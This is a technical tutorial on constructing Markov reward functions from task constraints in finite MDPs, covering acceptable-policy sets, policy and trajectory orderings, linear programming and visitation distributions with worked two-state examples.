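# Constructing reward functions from task constraints in finite Markov decision processes

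## What is given, what is sought, and the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number it receives after each action. In reward design, a designer knows the agent's environment and the behaviour she wants there, and must find a reward function under which a reward-maximising agent will prefer that behaviour to the alternatives. If the environment is finite and she can write what she wants as constraints on the agent's behaviour, those constraints are linear in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

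*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest treatment of the problem in this form. Its main aim was to examine the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. This required a way to decide whether any reward function could express a particular task in a particular environment.

A designer who already knows the right policy often has no good reason to use rewards in a toy environment, since she can install the policy directly. Designing a reward function makes more sense when she cannot set the agent's policy and can only offer it incentives. It also makes sense as theory, because if no reward function can express a task, then maximising reward is the wrong method for that task, at least in that environment.

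Starting from known behaviour goes against the textbook advice. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend rewarding what one wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should get a reward only for winning, because if it also got one for capturing pieces, it might capture pieces and lose the game. This advice suits a designer who does not know the best policy, but the designer here knows it, or at least knows which policies she would accept.

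### States, actions, policies and values

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has six parts:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- γ, the discount factor, at least 0 and (here) less than 1;
- s₀, the start state;
- R, the reward function.

The environment, E = (S, A, T, γ, s₀), is everything in the decision process except the reward function R. Abel and colleagues call it a controlled Markov process. The designer is given E and must supply R.

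"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this is a requirement on the state, which must include anything from the past that affects the future.

A Markov reward function obeys a similar restriction. It is a fixed assignment of numbers to states, R(s), to state-action pairs, R(s, a), or to transitions, R(s, a, s′), and it ignores how the agent got there. It cannot pay the agent for taking one action only on condition that it took a different one a step earlier, unless the state happens to record the earlier action. The transition form looks richer than the state-action form, but in a single environment with known probabilities it adds nothing to what policies can be worth. One can replace R(s, a, s′) by its average over next states,

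R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summing over s′,

and every policy keeps the value it had. From here on, R(s, a) is the default.

A deterministic policy π picks one action, π(s), in each state s. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| such policies, a finite but possibly very large number.

To compare policies one needs the return, the discounted sum of rewards along a single run. Write Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at time t, keeping small letters for particular states and actions. Then

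G = R(S₀, A₀) + γ R(S₁, A₁) + γ² R(S₂, A₂) + …

A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V(π, s) = E[G | S₀ = s, π].

The start-state value is V(π, s₀), or V(π) for short, and it is the number on which most of what follows turns. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one. The action value Q(π, s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following π from then on:

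Q(π, s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(π, s′), summing over s′.

If a is the action π would have picked anyway, Q(π, s, a) is just V(π, s). Putting π(s) in place of a therefore gives one linear equation for each state,

V(π, s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(π, s′).

These are the Bellman equations for π. Solving them together gives the value of every state.

### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Both actions move the agent to the other state with certainty. The agent starts in s₀, and γ = 0.5. It therefore alternates between s₀ and s₁ forever, and chooses only which action to take on each visit.

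There are four deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues, whose counterexamples also use two states and two actions, label each policy with two subscripts, the first for the action in s₀ and the second for the action in s₁. So π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁.

Suppose the designer wants π₁₂. She tries rewards of 1 for taking a₁ in s₀, 1 for taking a₂ in s₁, and 0 for the other two state-action pairs.

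| Policy | Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Rewards received | Start-state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | a₁ | a₁ | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 4/3 |
| π₁₂ | a₁ | a₂ | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 2 |
| π₂₁ | a₂ | a₁ | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| π₂₂ | a₂ | a₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 2/3 |

The policy π₁₂ earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. For π₁₁ the Bellman equations are V(π₁₁, s₀) = 1 + 0.5 V(π₁₁, s₁) and V(π₁₁, s₁) = 0 + 0.5 V(π₁₁, s₀). Substituting the second into the first gives V(π₁₁, s₀) = 1 + 0.25 V(π₁₁, s₀), so V(π₁₁, s₀) = 4/3. The action value Q(π₁₂, s₀, a₂) is the value of taking a₂ first in s₀ and following π₁₂ afterwards. It equals 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 2 for following π₁₂ from the start.

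So the guess works, and the value of π₁₂ is 2/3 higher than that of the next best policy. A reward function that depends only on the state, R(s), would not have worked, because all four policies pass through the same sequence of states and would therefore have the same value, whichever two numbers the designer picked.

Now leave the four rewards as unknowns. The start-state value of π₁₂ becomes

V(π₁₂) = R(s₀, a₁) + ½ R(s₁, a₂) + ¼ R(s₀, a₁) + ⅛ R(s₁, a₂) + …

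A policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights determined by the environment and the policy, both of which the designer already knows. The requirement that π₁₂ have a higher value than π₁₁ is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and the same holds for any two policies in any finite environment.

### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of finding values for real unknowns that make a weighted sum of them, the objective, as large or as small as possible while satisfying a finite list of constraints. Each constraint requires another weighted sum of the unknowns to be at most, at least or exactly equal to a constant. Any choice of values that satisfies all the constraints is a feasible solution.

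Any linear program has an optimal solution, is infeasible, or is unbounded, and only one of these can be true. Lecture notes from Carleton University give a small example of each. Maximising x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1 gives a best value of ½, which infinitely many pairs (x, y) reach. A program that requires x to be at most 1 and at least 2 is infeasible because no number satisfies both constraints. The program that minimises x subject only to x ≤ 0 is unbounded because x can always be lower.

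In reward design, the unknowns are the rewards, one for each state-action pair, so the example has four. Unboundedness is a practical concern because rewards have no natural scale. Doubling all four rewards in the example doubles every gap between policies.

### How the question arose

The reverse problem, inferring a reward function from behaviour, was studied first. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions could explain behaviour that an observer takes to be optimal, and they already used a linear program to pick one. Their difficulty was that any given policy is optimal under a great many reward functions, including the one that is 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. A designer also needs the unwanted policies to do worse, and this requirement can make her problem unsolvable.

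*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) moved from explaining behaviour to inducing it. In its setting, an interested party offers an agent limited incentives to influence its decisions. In 2008, Zhang and Parkes had approached policy teaching with mixed-integer programming, which is generally much harder to solve than linear programming. According to the literature survey in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the 2009 research showed that a feasible solution of a linear program is enough to supply the reward function.

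In 2021, Abel and colleagues mainly added a clearer separation between the question of what a task is and the question of what kind of signal can express it. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a learning signal. Reward, they suggest, answers the second question and need not answer the first. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) show how varied Alice's starting point might be, with examples such as the sentence "balance this pole", a picture of the winning positions in chess, or something more traditional like a value function. It makes sense to ask whether reward can capture the task only after she has fixed a precise notion of task. In the paper, Abel and colleagues consider three such notions: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking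 of trajectories.

Abel and Ho, two of the 2021 group, have since described the separation in terms borrowed from linguistics. Their paper *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward as syntax whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. In the two-state example, Alice could add 3 to all four rewards, which would raise every start-state value by 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 without changing the ranking of the policies. Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), starts from the observation that countless reward functions yield the same optimal behaviour. It combines a target policy with a set of permitted reward functions and an explicit objective for choosing among them.

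### The problem statement and its assumptions

Abel and colleagues call the problem REWARDDESIGN. The input is an environment E = (S, A, T, γ, s₀) and a task, and the output is a reward function R such that the MDP formed by E and R realises the task. An MDP realises a task if it satisfies every constraint in the task exactly, as measured by start-state values or, for tasks about trajectories, by returns. If no Markov reward function does this, a correct algorithm must report that none exists. For the task "π₁₂ is the only acceptable policy", the rewards in the table above are a solution.

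*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward (2023)* poses a version of the problem in which Alice lists good and bad policies, and the reward function must make every good policy optimal and every bad policy suboptimal.

The 2021 paper lists six assumptions, and its results depend on them.

1. *Reward functions are Markov and deterministic.* The same state and action always earn the same number. The paper's reasons for leaving out rewards that depend on history are partly convention and partly cost, since the number of possible histories explodes with their length.

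2. *The policies of interest are deterministic.* Sutton and Barto's definition is wider and lets a policy assign probabilities to actions. Under the narrower one, Alice always has a finite list of policies to sort.

3. *The environment is finite.* Alice also knows it exactly, transition probabilities included. She needs them to work out what each policy is worth.

4. *The discount factor belongs to the environment.* Alice takes γ as she finds it. In practice designers often do choose it, and the paper's own description of Alice leaves room for that, but REWARDDESIGN as stated does not.

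5. *Reward's effect on learning does not count.* Reward can define a task, and it can also leave a trail of hints that helps an agent learn the task faster. Only the first role matters here. A reward function may therefore realise a task perfectly and still be nearly useless to a real learner, for example because the gap between good and bad policies is tiny. For anyone who hopes to train an agent on the output, this is probably the assumption to worry about most.

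6. *Start-state value, or return, is the right measure.* Alice might prefer to average over several possible starting states, but that changes little: she can add a new start state from which every action leads to the desired mixture. She might also ask for good policies to beat bad ones from every state, which is a different requirement, and the paper sets it aside for simplicity. One consequence of using only the start state is that two policies which differ solely in a state the agent never reaches have the same value under every reward function. The two-state example avoids this, because every policy visits both states.

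## Writing the task as constraints on policies or trajectories

Before Alice can set up a linear program, she has to write the task as equations and inequalities. For the three kinds of task that Abel and colleagues consider, these compare either the values of policies or the returns of trajectories (finite sequences of states and actions).

### Why naming the best policy is not enough

The most familiar way to define a task is to name an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, Alice can assign a reward of 0 to the policy's action in each state and −1 to every other action. But this reward function also ranks all the other policies, and Alice has not specified how they should be ranked.

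Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The grid is four cells wide and three high, with a wall in one cell, a goal in the top right corner and a fire just below it. Reaching the goal or the fire ends the episode. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire and standing in the start cell forever are both just non-optimal, even though most designers would much prefer the agent to stand still.

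A reward function can have the right optimal policy and still rank the other policies badly. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) has an example where the rewards are −1 for the fire, 0 for the goal and −0.9 for every other cell, and γ = 0.9. If moves always succeed, and the agent can reach the goal in five moves and the fire in four, going to the goal is worth −3.69, going into the fire −3.75, and standing still −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9. A perfect maximiser goes to the goal, but an agent that has learned slightly less well could easily end up in the fire, which is worth almost as much.

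Giving the fire the lowest reward and the goal the highest, as these rewards do, does not ensure that better behaviour earns more reward. For their version of the grid, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions at random, all with a lower reward for the fire than for ordinary cells and a higher one for the goal. For 90.5% of them, the reward-maximising policy was inferior to some other policy, meaning that it did no better at reaching the goal early or at staying out of the fire, and did worse on at least one of the two.

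Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of policies mainly because training in complex environments often fails to find the optimal policy. The reward function then has to correctly rank the suboptimal policies that training might produce. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same reason.

The same mistake occurs outside toy grids. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return.

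### Sets of acceptable policies

Let Π be the set of all deterministic policies in the environment. A *set of acceptable policies*, or SOAP, is any non-empty subset Π_G of Π. The policies outside it form the bad set, Π_B. Abel and colleagues distinguish two ways for a reward function to realise a SOAP:

- *Equal realisation:* V(π) = V(π′) > V(β) for all good policies π and π′ and every bad policy β.
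- *Range realisation:* V(π) > V(β) for every good policy π and every bad policy β.

Under equal realisation, every good policy is optimal. Under range realisation, the good policies may differ in value, as long as some cut-off separates them from the bad ones. Every equal realisation is therefore also a range realisation. The converse is false (Proposition 3.1 of the 2021 paper), and the two-state example is enough to prove it.

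Suppose Alice accepts every policy except the one that always takes a₂, so Π_G = {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁}. The policies π₁₁ and π₂₂ between them use each of the four state-action pairs once, and so do π₁₂ and π₂₁. The agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, so each pair has the same weight in any policy that uses it. Hence, for every reward function,

V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁).

If the three good policies all have value v, then π₂₂ must have value v as well, and the bad policy ties with the good ones. Equal realisation is impossible. (The published proof states that a tie between π₁₂ and π₂₁ already forces this. It does not: rewards of 1 for a₁ in s₀, 2 for a₁ in s₁ and 0 for a₂ give both policies 4/3 and π₂₂ 0. The tie must include π₁₁, as equal realisation requires, so the proposition stands.)

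Range realisation succeeds with a reward of +1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ in both states.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value from s₀ | Value from s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | yes | 2 | 2 |
| π₁₂ | yes | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| π₂₁ | yes | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| π₂₂ | no | −2 | −2 |

The good policies in a range realisation can be well below optimal, although Abel and colleagues describe them as near-optimal. Here π₂₁ is 8/3 below the best policy, on a scale from −2 to 2. An agent that fully maximises reward will pick π₁₁, and it will follow one of the other two good policies only if it stops short of the optimum. If Alice wants the agent to be indifferent among the good policies, she needs equal realisation.

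Skalse and Abate give a simple test for whether a reward function can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Alice must be able to list the allowed actions for each state so that the acceptable policies are exactly those that use only allowed actions. The set {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁} fails because its policies use both actions in both states. Both actions would therefore have to be allowed in each state, which would make π₂₂ acceptable too.

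This also suggests a much shorter way to write a SOAP, which is to list the allowed actions in each state. The grid has nine cells in which the agent chooses among four moves, so it has 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. If Alice allows two moves in each cell, she accepts 512 policies with nine short entries. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes acceptable policies in this way but exempts states that a policy never visits. With that exemption, such a task always has an equal realisation. Alice gives a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest, so a policy's start-state value is 0 if it never takes a forbidden action and negative if it has any chance of taking one.

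Banihashem and colleagues also require less than Abel and colleagues do. They require every policy within a fixed distance of the optimum to be acceptable, but they don't require every acceptable policy to do well. This matters for the set {π₁₂, π₂₁}, which no Markov reward can realise in either the equal or the range sense. A designer who would be happy with either policy can make π₁₂ the only optimal one. I suspect this is enough for many practical designers.

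A SOAP's main weakness is that it has only two grades. In the grid, standing still and walking into the fire are both bad, and Alice can't rank one below the other. She also has to grade every policy, unless she uses the variant in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, which lets her leave some out.

### Partial orderings of policies

A *policy ordering* (PO) is a partial ranking of the deterministic policies. Each entry compares two policies. If Alice ranks π above π′, the reward function must make V(π) > V(π′), and if she ranks them equal, it must make V(π) = V(π′). In the grid, she can now rank going to the goal above standing still, and standing still above walking into the fire. A PO can also express any equal SOAP by ranking the acceptable policies equal to each other and above all the others.

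Alice should distinguish between declaring two policies equal and not comparing them. An equality is a demanding constraint because the two values must match exactly. Leaving a pair out adds no constraint, but any reward function will still rank the pair, since it gives every policy a value. If Alice cares how a pair is ranked, she has to include it.

Such detail can make the list very long. Ranking all the policies in the grid from best to worst takes 262,143 comparisons, even if she compares each policy only with the next one down. She may be able to state a rule instead. For each policy, Zhou and colleagues add up the probabilities of being in the fire at each step up to time t, and do the same for the goal. One policy ranks above another if, at every t, its fire total is no higher and its goal total is no lower, and at least one total differs. This rule doesn't settle trade-offs, such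 as whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal justifies an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle.

A PO is purely ordinal, so it cannot specify how much better one policy is than another. Alice can require that standing still rank above entering the fire, but not that the gap between them be larger than the gap between reaching the goal and standing still.

### Partial orderings of trajectories

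A *trajectory ordering*, or TO, ranks sequences of N state-action pairs that begin in s₀. Write such a trajectory as τ = (s₀, a₀), …, (s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}), where the subscripts now count time steps. Its return is

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹ R(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}).

If Alice ranks τ above τ′, the reward function must satisfy G(τ) > G(τ′), and if she ranks them equally, G(τ) = G(τ′). These constraints involve no expectation, because a trajectory fixes the states and actions. In the two-state example with N = 2, ranking "a₁, then a₂" above "a₁, then a₁" gives R(s₀, a₁) + ½R(s₁, a₂) > R(s₀, a₁) + ½R(s₁, a₁), which reduces to R(s₁, a₂) > R(s₁, a₁).

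People often find trajectories easier to judge than policies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends comparing pairs of trajectories because people struggle to score drives consistently but can sometimes easily tell which of two was better. A trajectory ordering (TO) also suits tasks with deadlines. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the task is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty steps.

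A task constraint stated in one sentence can cover an enormous number of trajectories. With four actions, there are 4³⁰ possible action sequences of length thirty, or about 10¹⁸, and random transitions multiply the trajectories further. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, avoid listing them in advance. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable outcomes, and they ask the designer to compare one pair of hypothetical trajectories at a time. Each answer gives a linear constraint that rules out some of the remaining weights, and the algorithm chooses each question so that either answer leaves some weights possible. The answers therefore never conflict, even when some are wrong, so the method can't use contradictions to detect errors.

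A trajectory also doesn't show the risk the agent took. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that random outcomes are already settled by the time one compares trajectories. For example, an agent might walk along the edge of the fire in a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways, and happen not to slip. It is unclear whether Alice should judge what happened or what could have happened. A TO assigns a return only to what happened, while the agent must choose a policy, which is a gamble over trajectories.

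The driving study shows how much this can matter. It asks how likely success would have to be before a reward function rated driving as highly as staying parked. If p is the probability of success and 1 − p the probability of a crash, the break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Ranking the three outcomes correctly does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Two of the nine reward functions correctly ranked the parked car above the crash, but none of the nine required safer driving than the study's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

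Another limitation is that a TO covers only N steps, while an agent that maximises the start-state value also counts the rewards after them. And some trajectories do not come from any deterministic policy. In the two-state example with N = 3, the agent takes the same action on both visits to s₀ in only four of the eight trajectories.

Realising a TO is all or nothing, so researchers have also proposed a score for partial agreement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which works with full or partial rankings. In the form given in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), it is

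(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P counts the pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, Q those on which they disagree, X₀ those that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ those that only the person ties. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Every pair counts the same, however. A driving reward that puts success first but a crash above staying parked gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a score of 1/3, and the number gives no hint of how serious the error is.

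### Where to measure value, and what rewards may depend on

The inequalities for SOAPs and POs all use the start-state value, and a different start state can reverse them. In the table above, π₁₂ has a higher value than π₂₁ from s₀ but a lower value from s₁. Pitis objects to ranking bare policies in general because the ranking depends on where the agent is.

If Alice cares about several starting points, she can use the stricter all-state criterion, which requires each comparison to hold from every state. Let g₀ be the amount by which the reward for a₁ exceeds that for a₂ in s₀, and g₁ the same difference in s₁. For π₁₂ to beat π₂₁ from s₀, g₀ must exceed ½g₁. For π₁₂ to beat π₂₁ from s₁ as well, g₀ must exceed 2g₁. The rewards in the table have g₀ = g₁ = 2 and meet only the first condition, but g₀ = 5 and g₁ = 2 would meet both.

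She can instead average over starting states with probabilities μ(s), by adding the extra start state mentioned earlier. If that state is s* and all its actions earn 0, then

V(π, s*) = γ Σ μ(s) V(π, s), summing over s,

which ranks policies exactly as the average does. With equal chances of starting in s₀ and s₁, the table's rewards make π₁₂ and π₂₁ tie at 0. The reward in s* should be the same for every action, because otherwise a meaningless extra choice would affect the ranking.

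Alice must also decide what the rewards may depend on. State rewards are too weak even for the two-state example. Transition rewards can't express any more tasks about policies than state-action rewards can, but they can express more TOs. Suppose actions a and b each lead from s₀ to either x or y at random, and action c follows in every case. Alice prefers that a lead to x rather than y, and that b lead to y rather than x. With state-action rewards, the first preference requires R(x, c) > R(y, c) and the second requires R(x, c) < R(y, c), so they can't satisfy both, but transition rewards can.

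### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

Such policies always tie, so no reward function can express a task that ranks one above another. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent never reaches s₁ from s₀, and only π₂₁ is acceptable, so π₂₁ would need a higher value than π₂₂. The all-state criterion doesn't help if every comparison must be strict, because the two policies still tie at s₀.

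Pitis rules out such preferences with an axiom that a rational agent is indifferent between two policies at a state if they generate the same process from that state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) derives preferences over policies from the outcomes they produce, so it also allows no preference between policies with the same outcomes.

The error is easy to make in larger environments. Suppose moves in the grid always succeed, and Alice's favourite policy goes up the left side and along the top to the goal. It visits five of the nine cells where the agent has a choice. The moves it prescribes in the other four make no difference, so 4⁴ = 256 policies, including this one, behave identically. If she lists only one of them as acceptable, her task is impossible. She has to list all 256, or leave the other 255 out of the comparison.

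*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* turns this into a formal condition. A task is consistent if no good policy has the same visitation distribution as a bad one. Two policies have the same visitation distribution if they take each action in each state equally often in expectation, after discounting. For deterministic policies, Alice can check this without arithmetic by tracing which states each good policy can reach and looking for a bad policy that takes the same action in each of them.

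### A checklist before any computation

1. *Fix the environment, including γ and the start state.* If g₀ = 0.8 and g₁ = 1 in the two-state example, π₁₂ beats π₂₁ at γ = 0.5 and loses at γ = 0.9.

2. *Choose policies or trajectories.* If the task involves avoiding risks that may not materialise, rank policies.

3. *Include the failures.* Write down the worst thing the agent could do and what happens if it does nothing, and rank both.

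4. *For a SOAP, decide what counts as success.* Must all the acceptable policies tie, must each beat every bad one, or is it enough that the agent ends up with an acceptable one?

5. *Use equality only where a tie is needed.* If either order would do, leave the pair out.

6. *Look for loops.* If π₁₁ ranks above π₁₂, π₁₂ equals π₂₁, and π₂₁ ranks above π₁₁, no numbers can satisfy the list.

7. *Look for policies that differ only in states they never reach.* Put them in the same grade or drop the comparison.

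8. *Check that every trajectory is possible.* Each must begin in s₀, have exactly N state-action pairs and use only transitions with positive probability. If an episode ends early, repeat the terminal state, with a reward of 0, until the trajectory is long enough.

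## Computing visitation distributions

The value of π₁₂ appeared earlier as an endless weighted sum of rewards, but only two rewards occur in it. R(s₀, a₁) has the weights 1, ¼, 1/16 and so on, and R(s₁, a₂) has ½, ⅛, 1/32 and so on. Collecting terms gives

V(π₁₂) = 4/3 R(s₀, a₁) + 2/3 R(s₁, a₂).

These weights, together with zeros for the two pairs that π₁₂ never uses, are its visitation distribution.

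### From discounted probabilities to a dot product

For an agent that starts in s₀ and follows π, Abel and colleagues define

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The quantity ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t weighted by γᵗ. It is also called the occupancy measure, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls it discounted visit counts. If the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, ρ(s, a) is the undiscounted expected number of visits before it stops.

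The link to value takes four lines:

V(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[R(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

= Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍s,a₎ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) R(s, a)

= Σ₍s,a₎ R(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

= Σ₍s,a₎ R(s, a) ρ(s, a).

Only the third line needs care, because it switches the order of an infinite sum and a finite one. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) note in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that bounded rewards and a discount below 1 make the infinite sum converge well enough to allow the switch.

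So V(π) = R · ρ, the dot product of two vectors with one entry per state-action pair. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as splitting evaluation into a step that does not involve the reward function, followed by a linear step. Alice can therefore compute ρ once for each policy and reuse it for any reward function she considers. The requirement that π have a higher value than π′ becomes R · (ρ − ρ′) > 0.

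Setting every reward to 1 shows that the entries of ρ sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is a useful check on the computed values. If rewards depend on transitions, the vector needs |S||A||S| entries, and the entry for (s, a, s′) is ρ(s, a) T(s′ | s, a).

### The matrix formula

Nobody has to add up the infinite series. Let d(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, whatever the action, and let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is T(s′ | s, π(s)). Every visit to s′ either happens at time 0 or comes one step after a visit to some state, so

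d(s′) = e(s′) + γ Σ P(s, s′) d(s), summing over s,

where e is the start-state vector, with a 1 for s₀ and 0 elsewhere. In matrix form this is d = e + γPᵀd, which gives

d = (I − γPᵀ)⁻¹ e.

The transpose is there because the equation for s′ collects visits from column s′ of P, and ordinary matrix multiplication works along rows.

The inverse always exists when γ < 1. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument. Take any non-zero vector x, and let m be the largest absolute value among its entries. Each entry of Px is a weighted average of entries of x, so none exceeds m in absolute value, and x − γPx must have an entry of absolute value at least (1 − γ)m > 0. Hence I − γP sends no non-zero vector to zero, so it and its transpose are invertible.

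When the rewards are known, almost the same formula gives the values of all states as (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where r lists the reward that π earns in each state, as in *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (2026). Alice doesn't know the rewards yet, so she needs the version with the transpose, which covers every reward function for a fixed start state.

For a deterministic policy π, the state-action visits are ρ(s, a) = d(s) if a = π(s) and 0 otherwise. For a policy that picks actions at random, ρ(s, a) is d(s) times the probability of picking a in s. One could also compute ρ directly from a larger matrix over state-action pairs, but there is little reason to, because that requires solving |S||A| equations instead of |S|.

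### The running example in full

Both actions move the agent to the other state, so P is the same for all four policies: its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). With γ = ½, the matrix I − γPᵀ has rows (1, −½) and (−½, 1). Its determinant is ¾, and its inverse has rows (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3). Multiplying by e = (1, 0) picks out the first column, so

d(s₀) = 4/3 and d(s₁) = 2/3.

Summing the visits directly gives the same values, 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = 2/3. (The second column of the inverse, 2/3 and 4/3, gives the visits for an agent that starts in s₁.) Each policy then assigns these visits to the actions it takes.

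| Vector | (s₀, a₁) | (s₀, a₂) | (s₁, a₁) | (s₁, a₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ₁₁ | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| ρ₁₂ | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| ρ₂₁ | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| ρ₂₂ | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |

Each row sums to 1/(1 − ½) = 2. With Alice's first rewards, R = (1, 0, 0, 1), the four dot products are 4/3, 2, 0 and 2/3, the same values as from the Bellman equations.

Adding the rows in pairs gives

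ρ₁₁ + ρ₂₂ = (4/3, 4/3, 2/3, 2/3) = ρ₁₂ + ρ₂₁.

Taking the dot product with R gives V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) for every reward function. This is the identity that ruled out an equal realisation of {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁}. It depends only on the environment, so Alice can find it before she considers any rewards.

The equal weights depend on the fact that the actions do not affect where the agent goes. Suppose instead that taking a₂ in s₁ keeps the agent in s₁. Then π₁₂ and π₂₂ visit each state once in discounted terms, while π₁₁ and π₂₁ still have visits of 4/3 and 2/3. The plain identity fails, but a weighted one replaces it:

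3ρ₁₁ + 4ρ₂₂ = 4ρ₁₂ + 3ρ₂₁ = (4, 4, 2, 4).

### The set of all visitation distributions

The equation for d holds for any policy once the visits are split by action:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = e(s′) + γ Σ₍s,a₎ T(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a), for every state s′.

These are the flow equations. The left side counts departures from s′, and the right side counts arrivals, including the start. In *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Li (2026) write them as (D − γP)x = α. Here x is the vector of visits, α is the distribution of the start state, P now has a column for every state-action pair, and D is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds up the visits to each state.

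Every policy's vector satisfies the flow equations and has no negative entries. The converse also holds if policies may choose at random. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites it as a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Given a non-negative solution, the policy that produces it takes action a in state s with probability

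π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), summing over a′.

In a state with no visits, the denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* states that two policies have the same visitation vector if and only if they agree in every state where that vector has nonzero visits.

Because the conditions are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set is convex. The midpoint of ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the midpoint of ρ₁₂ and ρ₂₁. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to choose its action has this vector, and so does an agent that tosses a coin once at the start to choose between π₁₁ and π₂₂ and then follows that policy forever. Although the second agent never changes its action and the first can, every Markov reward function gives them the same value.

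*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole set of visitation vectors as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' vectors, meaning all their weighted averages. This set lies in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), which is 2 in the example, although the vectors have four entries. The flow equations force the two entries for s₀ to sum to 4/3 and the two for s₁ to sum to 2/3, which leaves a rectangle with the four policies at its corners. π₁₁ and π₂₂ are at opposite corners, so the identity above holds because the diagonals of a rectangle bisect each other.

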